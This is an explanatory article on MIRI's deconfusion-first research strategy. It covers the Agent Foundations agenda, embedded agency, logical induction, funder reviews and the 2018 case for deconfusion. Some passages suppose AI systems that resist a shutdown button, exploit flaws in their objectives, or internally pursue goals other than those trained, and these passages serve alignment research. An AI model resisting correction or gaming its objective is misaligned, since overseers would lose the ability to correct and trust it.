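# The rise and retreat of the deconfusion-first strategy at MIRI

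## MIRI and the meaning of deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. From 2013 to 2020 it put most of its effort into technical research. In 2018 it called the aim of that research "deconfusion", which meant producing concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. The deconfusion-first strategy was based on the view that nobody could make advanced AI reliably safe while basic ideas such as optimization and agency were muddled. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders said that their main research programme had largely failed. MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023, and in June 2024 it parted with the team that had pursued the older, mathematical side of the work.

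Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes AGI more broadly, as AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train by gradient descent. A network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and they mostly cannot work out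 those rules from the parameters.

### From speeding up AI to studying it

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into what he called "the Friendly AI problem", Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong about morality, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the rationality community, whose members try to improve their general reasoning. It shifted its focus to mathematical research in 2013, to an engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and to policy in 2023. Bourgon treats such changes as normal and says MIRI should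 drop any old belief or strategy that proves wrong.

Yudkowsky has stayed throughout, as a researcher and board member. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, was the main author of MIRI's 2014 research agenda and became executive director in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Malo Bourgon joined in 2012, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, and rose to chief operating officer. In 2023 MIRI made him chief executive, on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board, a title meant to reflect the weight his views already carried.

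Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski belonged to the Agent Foundations team, which worked on the 2014 agenda and its successors. In 2018, Garrabrant took over from Soares as the forecaster of MIRI's research progress. Both lost their positions when MIRI closed the team. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

### The 2013 decision

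By early 2013 the institute had changed its name, spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality, and transferred its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. After three months of planning, with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would also cut its public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

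The case against outreach was modest. It was unclear how much good more outreach would do, and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were taking on this work and had more prestige than MIRI.

The case for mathematics contains much of the later idea of deconfusion. MIRI divided the open questions into "philosophy problems", which people are too confused to state precisely, and "math problems", which they can. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem. One math problem was the Löbian obstacle, which is that a system reasoning by formal proof has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way. MIRI hoped that every philosophy problem would eventually become a math problem, as information had through Claude Shannon's work and complexity had through Andrey Kolmogorov's.

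There were also practical reasons. MIRI thought good strategy work was hard to buy, because few people could do it and little of the existing analysis was written down. Outsiders could engage with mathematics more easily. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of it appearing online. Workshops were cheap, at about $5,000 each, and the first, with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker for MIRI added that nobody else was going to start on the technical problems, and that some strategic insights would come only from working on them.

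MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted about as much public Friendly AI research from that year as from all earlier years combined. The following June, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) declared the new focus tested and validated and set a fundraising target of $1.7 million. That was a generous reading of the evidence, because the year's progress on the chosen problems could not show that solving them would help anyone align a real system. But the plan also reported that AI researchers who had begun to take the danger seriously were asking what technical work they could do about it.

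### The Agent Foundations agenda

MIRI answered on 23 December 2014 with a research agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They saw three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying good goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers need to correct their mistakes.

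Soares and Fallenstein argued that building such a system and testing it would not be enough. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary search program design an oscillator. The program produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. With a far more capable search process, Soares and Fallenstein argued, good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to behaviour outside them, and the designers would need to understand why the system should work.

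Their model for that understanding was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Shannon's 1950 paper showed how a machine could, in principle, find the best move by laying out all possible continuations as a branching tree and working backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too big to build, but the idea lets a programmer see what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

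The two researchers were not quite settled on how much depended on a solid theoretical understanding. The extract in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) calls it "necessary" for confidence that a system is aligned. The revised agenda replaces "necessary" with "important", though it still calls it crucial that certain theoretical insights come first where mistakes can cost lives. The researchers also granted that the theory might emerge in the ordinary course of AI research, and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

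Of the agenda's six topics, four concern reliable reasoning and action:

- Realistic world-models: how can a program learn about a universe that contains the program?
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available, given that the program will in fact take only one?
- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to things that follow from what it already knows, but that it has not had time to work out?
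- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can a system judge a successor smarter than itself, whose choices it cannot predict in detail?

The fifth topic, error tolerance, is about systems that do not resist correction. In one toy version, the goal is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The sixth, value specification, is about learning what people want. If the training examples label happy humans as good, a system may learn to value human-shaped objects that imitate happiness.

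By MIRI's own scores, its progress was uneven. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates progress on each topic from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) for each year from 2015 to 2017. World-models and logical uncertainty together scored 5, 5 and 2; the 2016 work included logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Decision theory scored 3 every year, and Vingean reflection scored 3, 4 and 4. Error tolerance scored 1, 1 and 2, and value specification 1, 2 and 1. The researchers were judging their own work, so the high scores deserve more caution than the low ones, which fall on the topics closest to keeping an actual system under control.

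In July 2016 MIRI added an agenda on machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) set out eight research areas, and MIRI promised to spend about half of the team's time on them. To distinguish the two agendas, MIRI gave the 2014 document its present title, and "Agent Foundations" became the name of the older line of work.

### An agent inside its world

Garrabrant and Demski later recast most of the 2014 problems as parts of a single problem, which they called embedded agency. They began publishing the explanation in October 2018 with *Embedded Agents*. The full version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller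 separating her from it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can study and alter herself, and her parts may come to work against each other.

Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's model AIXI describes an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs count for more. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so the worlds AIXI considers never include AIXI itself, whereas Emmy has to consider worlds that include her.

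The trouble this causes reaches down to the word "choose". Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that can take $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. The second option looks certain. Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose a proof of P exists. The program finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program does not take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove that this is so. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it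 can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

So the proof exists, and given enough time to search, the program always takes the $5. More computation does not help, because the fault is in the notion of what would happen if the program did something it is not going to do.

### What deconfusion produces

Soares named this kind of work in a research update from MIRI (2018), which several colleagues helped write. He wrote that deconfusion means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seemed to show that eight equals zero. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused than he was.

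Georg Cantor cleared this up in the nineteenth century by treating two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight new objects are added to the counting numbers, the new objects can be paired with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on, so the collection is no bigger than before. Subtraction, however, has no fixed answer. Removing all the counting numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above eight leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. The ten-year-old's mistake was to assume that "infinity minus infinity" named a definite quantity. By twenty, Soares could reason about infinity without this confusion, even without Cantor's talent, because other people had taught him the concepts.

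MIRI did not expect its results to be working machines, any more than Cantor's definition was one. It contrasted deconfusion with attempts to make current AI systems more robust, meaning less prone to fail in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer can apply a robustness technique to a system and measure whether it fails less often. Deconfusion instead lets researchers precisely state questions they couldn't before, without changing any existing system. MIRI hoped that later engineers would then know what to build.

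This makes deconfusion work hard to judge from outside. Soares admitted that, for now, people would have to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Cantor's success is clear because mathematicians have had more than a century to use his work, but a donor to MIRI in 2018 had to take much more on trust.

### Two bodies of work

MIRI pursued deconfusion in two separate efforts. Agent Foundations was mathematical and largely public, and ran from the 2014 agenda through embedded agency. The 2017 programme, which was distinct from the 2016 machine-learning agenda, was largely unpublished and relied on engineers, who built software to test the researchers' intuitions. Bourgon's history describes the 2017 programme as MIRI's primary focus from 2017 to 2020, but the two efforts overlapped. In 2018 MIRI still said that the embedded agency problems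 were a major focus and that it was studying them in parallel with the 2017 programme.

The two efforts also ended separately. When Soares wrote in December 2020 that a research push had "largely failed", he meant the one begun in 2017. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. According to Bourgon, the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to enlarge it. That team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. *MIRI updates* attributes this to the rapid advance of AI capabilities, which had made Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time to matter.

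## Logical induction, a result MIRI counted as deconfusion

In 2018, Soares cited logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, as an example of successful deconfusion. He and four MIRI colleagues had published it in September 2016 as part of the Agent Foundations work. It is a convenient case for judging deconfusion because the mathematics is public and complete, and because a funder was paying experts to assess MIRI's work on the same subject at about the same time.

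### Doubt that thinking can settle

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows what program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see or because the program calculates something they have not had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They can resolve their uncertainty about the digit by thinking alone, but they need an observation to learn how the coin landed.

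Ordinary probability theory works well for the coin but badly for the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory describes someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from what they know. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the law until somebody proves the implication, but this doesn't settle what probability the reasoner should use before then.

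MIRI cared about this because it expected any AGI to face questions it could not fully think through. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, even described the whole problem of AI in these terms: there is some fact about how good the world will be after each action the system might take, and the system has to pick a good action without being able to calculate that fact.

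Earlier in 2016, MIRI researchers had written two papers that each solved part of the problem. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of statements known to exclude one another add up to at most 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method that learns from frequencies, so that after seeing many digits of π, it gives a distant digit the same chance of being a 5 as a 3. The simplest ways of doing these two things did not work together, and logical induction came from attempts to combine them.

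### Prices, proofs and traders

According to an old argument, a person's betting odds should obey the laws of probability because otherwise a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved can also win every time. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the gambling test but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

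"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every mathematical sentence has shares. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and has to buy and sell at that price. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities, so a price of $0.75 means a probability of 75%.

Meanwhile, a slow proof process adds sentences to a growing list, called Dₙ on day n, much as a community of mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner should get its prices roughly right well before the proofs appear.

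Traders put pressure on the prices. Each trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell each day from the history of prices. It must be efficiently computable, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change, because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced. Otherwise it is false and its shares are worthless. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents will trade at every price. If its orders change smoothly instead, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does nothing.

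To measure a trader's winnings when many sentences are still undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues valued its holdings in every "world" that the proofs so far leave open. A world W is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Let Tᵢ be the trader's deal on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

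{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W agrees with Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, yet its possible winnings grow without end. A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation at $0.60 each. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20 whichever one it is. The trader doesn't have to wait for a proof before making the deal. If the market keeps these prices forever and the trader repeats the deal daily, the trader's gain by day n is 0.20 × n dollars. That sum has no upper limit, so the market fails the criterion. But if the market corrects the prices after 50 days, the trader has made $10 and can make no more this way. The market may then still pass,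 as it may after any finite run of such mistakes.

Other profits depend on the proofs. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives only on day 100, the trader could be down by nearly $50 in some worlds before then. From day 100 onwards, every share is worth $1 in all the remaining worlds, and the trader gains another $0.50 each day.

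### What the criterion delivers

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any process of proof, a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Their program works through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one each day. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget allows. It then merges the copies into one large trader, giving the k-th trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b), and finds prices at which this merged trader can make almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's deals and the rest of the mixture can lose at most $2. The merged trader can't make unlimited gains at these prices, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

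The paper lists 17 properties, some decades old, that had been proposed for good reasoning about logical facts. The researchers designed their algorithm to satisfy two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more followed.

The most striking of the ten is that a logical inductor learns to predict statements before they are proved. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input n would prove the statement for that input, but could take an enormous time. After some point, a logical inductor gives the statement about input n a price close to $1 by day n, however long the run would last. This is because a trader could otherwise profit repeatedly. If the price on day n kept falling below $0.90, the trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. It would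 gain at least $0.10 each time and never have more than $1 at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

Logical inductors also learn frequencies. For a series of digits of π so far out that no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near $0.10 and stays there until the inductor can work out the digit.

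In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Each price converges, every theorem's price approaches $1, and the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. The inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current prices and to trust its future beliefs, which bears on the self-reference problems in the 2014 agenda.

### Why nobody can use the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and called their running time "abysmal". On each day the algorithm has to run a growing collection of traders, search through possible prices, and check the merged trader's position against every combination of true and false for the basic sentences involved. Ten such sentences have 1,024 combinations, and each further sentence doubles the number. The algorithm also does not prioritize sentences that matter to people, so a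 user interested in one conjecture could not direct it there.

The paper also proves that no program can calculate how quickly a logical inductor's prices settle, so a faster algorithm would not remove every limitation. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Then one could find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines for ever smaller margins. The search would eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can answer this question for every sentence. So someone who sees a price of $0.97 cannot tell in general whether it has nearly settled.

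Garrabrant and colleagues took Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, as their model. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every hypothesis that a computer could express, and no computer can run it. Even so, its basic method of pooling the advice of many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hoped that logical induction would lead to similar methods for uncertainty about logical facts, and that AI designers could one day compare their practical shortcuts with an ideal known to behave well.

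### An artifact of less confusion

By 2018 Soares was putting less weight on such uses. He wrote in MIRI's research update that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited that people could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. This mattered more to him than any single theorem or algorithm in the paper, which he called "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion", meaning a record of people having become less confused. Writing it had also made its authors even less confused.

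He said logical induction gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but he did not consider it a full answer to how such reasoning works.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, described in the same update how odd this looked from outside. MIRI had been so excited about logical induction that it checked whether releasing the result might be dangerous, even though the result contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said that without the concept of deconfusion, she would have thought most of MIRI's efforts inane.

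### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had made risks from advanced AI a focus area, found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess. In 2016 it set up a review of five of MIRI's best recent results. Its four technical advisers were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who published his own critique of the research in 2017, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

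Logical induction was among the five results, but MIRI had asked for confidentiality and had not yet written it up, so only Dewey and Christiano saw it, in a presentation. The two earlier papers on the same puzzle went to outside reviewers, so Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives a fair idea of what computer scientists disliked about this kind of work.

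One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* noted that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Time that grows like 2^(2^n), for example, exceeds four billion steps when n is 5. The same reviewer suspected that nobody could determine how close the algorithm's current answer was to its final one. *Logical Induction* later proved something very similar about its own prices. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. An internal reviewer objected that the guarantees covered only what a system would do eventually, whereas a real system thinks for a limited time and then acts. Under the heading "No Deep Transferable Insights", this reviewer doubted that the paper would illuminate much else, but found it more interesting that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning.

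*Asymptotic Convergence* received worse reviews. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, because the question arises from a lack of computing power.

Soares agreed with much of this. He replied that neither paper was especially compelling on its own and that MIRI was interested in the relationship between them. But he did not concede the point about running time. Existing theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable and did not cover mathematical statements at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful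 about how far basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first.

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A paper on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs was a notable exception. Its outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

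Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted a variety of approaches in the field and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date.

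A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Logical induction was a large part of the reason. A machine-learning researcher who was regarded as outstanding in the field and interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of it. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. It also worried less about the signal a grant would send, since it had by then made other grants in the area.

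The endorsement was weaker than the size of the grant suggests. Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable. But it saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. A funder can reasonably pay for such a chance, but a single enthusiastic review is better evidence that the mathematics was good than that it would help anyone align an AI system. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reports a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, made in February 2019.

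### Telling deconfusion from elegant mathematics

Someone could accept every theorem in *Logical Induction* and still doubt that it made AI less confusing. The best internal evidence that it did is that ten old requirements follow from one definition, which suggests that the definition captures something real about reasoning under limits. But mathematicians also value this kind of economy in pure mathematics, where they don't expect it to make machines safer.

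Yudkowsky offered a different sign of progress in comments that Soares published with the replies to the reviewers. He wrote that progress in AI safety mainly looks like conceptual clarity. He expected that ideas engineers can eventually use will probably have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem will think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's solutions looked mathematically hard, he thought it was probably still flailing. Logical induction fits this description only in part. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the core idea in one sentence about traders and unbounded profits, but the full paper on logical induction runs to more than 120 pages.

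Simplicity is an unreliable sign of a deep idea because trivial results look simple too. A reviewer who says that a graduate student could do the work in two days may have missed a deep idea or correctly spotted a shallow one. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that there was a 60% chance an outside reviewer would call *Inductive Coherence* "meh", with 20% each for "good" and "bad". For the other paper, he put "good" at only 8%. His forecasts were broadly right, but he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the other paper's result incorrect, and one reviewer found enough gaps in its proofs to say that the result was not yet established. MIRI then published clarifications. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence either way.

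A more telling test is whether an idea lets other people do something they could not do before. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers understood that a popular method called Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, so they developed a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects the error and improved the performance of modern systems. A clearer concept had helped them find a flaw in a real system, and anyone could check the repair. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. In 2016, the nearest equivalent he could report for logical induction was that it had already prompted some new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage.

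Soares admitted in MIRI's 2018 update that such demonstrations still gave only weak support. Many at MIRI were confident anyway, because they had long-term models of which small achievements indicate progress. In 2016 Soares had hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it chose. But by the 2018 update MIRI had decided to keep most new results private, so outsiders would see much less of that record.

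## The 2018 argument for deconfusion first

If outsiders had to take MIRI's results largely on trust, they needed a good reason to want such results at all. Soares gave one in the update that MIRI published in November 2018. He spread it over a long text that was also an appeal for recruits, but it comes down to six steps:

1. The more powerful an optimizer is, the more precisely people have to aim it.
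2. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are too muddled for that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care about safety.
3. People can reach AGI without better concepts, just as evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing.
4. So if AGI is to be safe, somebody has to improve the concepts first.
5. Improvements of this kind tend to come from small groups and in a fixed order, and they spread fast once the ideas are clear.
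6. MIRI was well placed to make them, and might finish before anyone built AGI.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the necessity claim, which is that nobody can align AI reliably unless deconfusion comes first. The timing claim is that researchers can achieve enough deconfusion before anyone builds AGI. It is based on the hope of finishing early enough and on the idea that clear concepts spread fast. The fit claim is that MIRI has the right people and methods for this work. It is based on MIRI's record and on the idea that small groups do such work best.

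### Why MIRI gave up outreach

Soares concluded that MIRI should aim only at research progress, not at getting machine-learning researchers to take safety more seriously or at building up the field.

The decision to do only research depends on all three claims being true, though none has to be certain. If ordinary engineering can align AGI, then persuading more engineers to try may do more good than any theory. If deconfusion is necessary but will take fifty years, and AGI is twenty years away, MIRI would do better to campaign for a delay. And if another group could do the research faster, MIRI could help most by sending it money and recruits.

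Soares agreed that well-targeted outreach can be highly valuable, but he thought that outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the work people did out of concern about AGI. He counted some technical research as outreach and field-building, because the researchers had chosen their problems partly to draw others in. He therefore thought MIRI would add more by working directly on the core problems, as he believed Paul Christiano was doing at OpenAI.

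Readers debated the drawbacks of private research in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post that linked to the update. Ben Pace thought that keeping research private was a very bad way to build a field but made sense for an organisation wholly focused on research progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet, and that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading what MIRI published. Soares had already accepted that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new people, but he expected faster research to outweigh the loss.

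### Aiming a powerful optimizer

An optimizer searches through possibilities for ones that score well by some standard. Suppose the standard contains a small mistake. If a weak search considers ten plans, the one with the highest score will probably be fairly good. A strong search that considers billions is much more likely to find a plan that scores well only because of the mistake, so a standard that is good enough for a weak search can be dangerous when the search is strong.

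Soares's main evidence that the concepts are muddled was that he could not explain them. If pressed on what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense. He gave the example of systems that reason about the real world. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, which is one reason nobody has to worry about them taking over the world, even on implausibly large computers. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world.

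But it is hard to say what that means. It cannot require correct physics, because ancient people reasoned well about the world without knowing that equations describe it. Perhaps the system has to contain a small model of all of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer and suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

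This is decent evidence that the concepts are unclear, but weaker evidence that engineers cannot work safely without better ones. People built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and when boilers exploded, engineers learned from the accidents. MIRI worried that no one would have the chance to learn from the failure of a sufficiently powerful AI.

The comparison with evolution supports two parts of the argument. Natural selection reached general intelligence by keeping whatever reproduced best, so AI developers could also get there by trial and error, and muddled concepts would not delay them. The brains that natural selection produced also did not pursue reproduction itself. People pursue things that used to correlate with having descendants, and they now enjoy ice cream and video games and use birth control. Soares feared that gradient descent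 would have a similar result, and that developers might train a system to be good at one thing and get one that internally pursues another.

John Maxwell, commenting on Bensinger's post, thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimize" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it to describe an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell wrote that the algorithms for these two activities are often quite different, and that the activities may not have much in common.

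The distinction is a good one, but the evolution story is about how one kind of optimization can produce the other. A search over genomes, which is optimization in the mathematical sense, produced people, who optimize their surroundings. Soares feared that gradient descent would also produce agents that do this. Evolution is only one example of a search that did, and, as Maxwell's comment shows, much of the danger disappears if the searches that AI developers run rarely produce agents with aims of their own.

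### The rocket comparison

Yudkowsky explained the same outlook in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in 2018. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) had already used a Moon mission to explain MIRI's research.

In the dialogue, people have aircraft but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, the sceptic, thinks people can reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and letting the pilot adjust the course. Beth, who works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, tells him that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, so it makes little difference who launches one.

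Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will get to the Moon in something fired from a cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

A reader who has Newton's laws can solve it in a few lines. A falling object drops about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 5 metres over a distance of 8 kilometres. If there were no air, a ball moving sideways at 8 kilometres a second would therefore keep falling without ever getting closer to the ground. In symbols, moving in a circle of radius R at speed v takes an acceleration of v²/R. Gravity supplies an acceleration of g, so the ball needs

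v = √(gR) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second.

This doesn't help anyone aim real cannons, but the same laws govern a flight to the Moon. Yudkowsky meant MIRI's own problems to be of this kind. Beth calls the cannonball puzzle "tiling positions", after MIRI's "tiling agents" problem, which concerns systems that build successors like themselves. Her "logical undiscreteness", which turns out to be calculus, stands for logical uncertainty.

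Alfonso also suspects that the institute wants a mathematical guarantee. Beth replies that no theorem could reassure her about a real rocket. She wants to get past "an approximately 0% chance of success", whereas he imagines that she is trying to raise 99% to 100%. She doesn't object to steering either, but she thinks it would not help without a course to hold. If engineers knew a course that would work in a vacuum, they could add steering jets and might reach their destination in practice.

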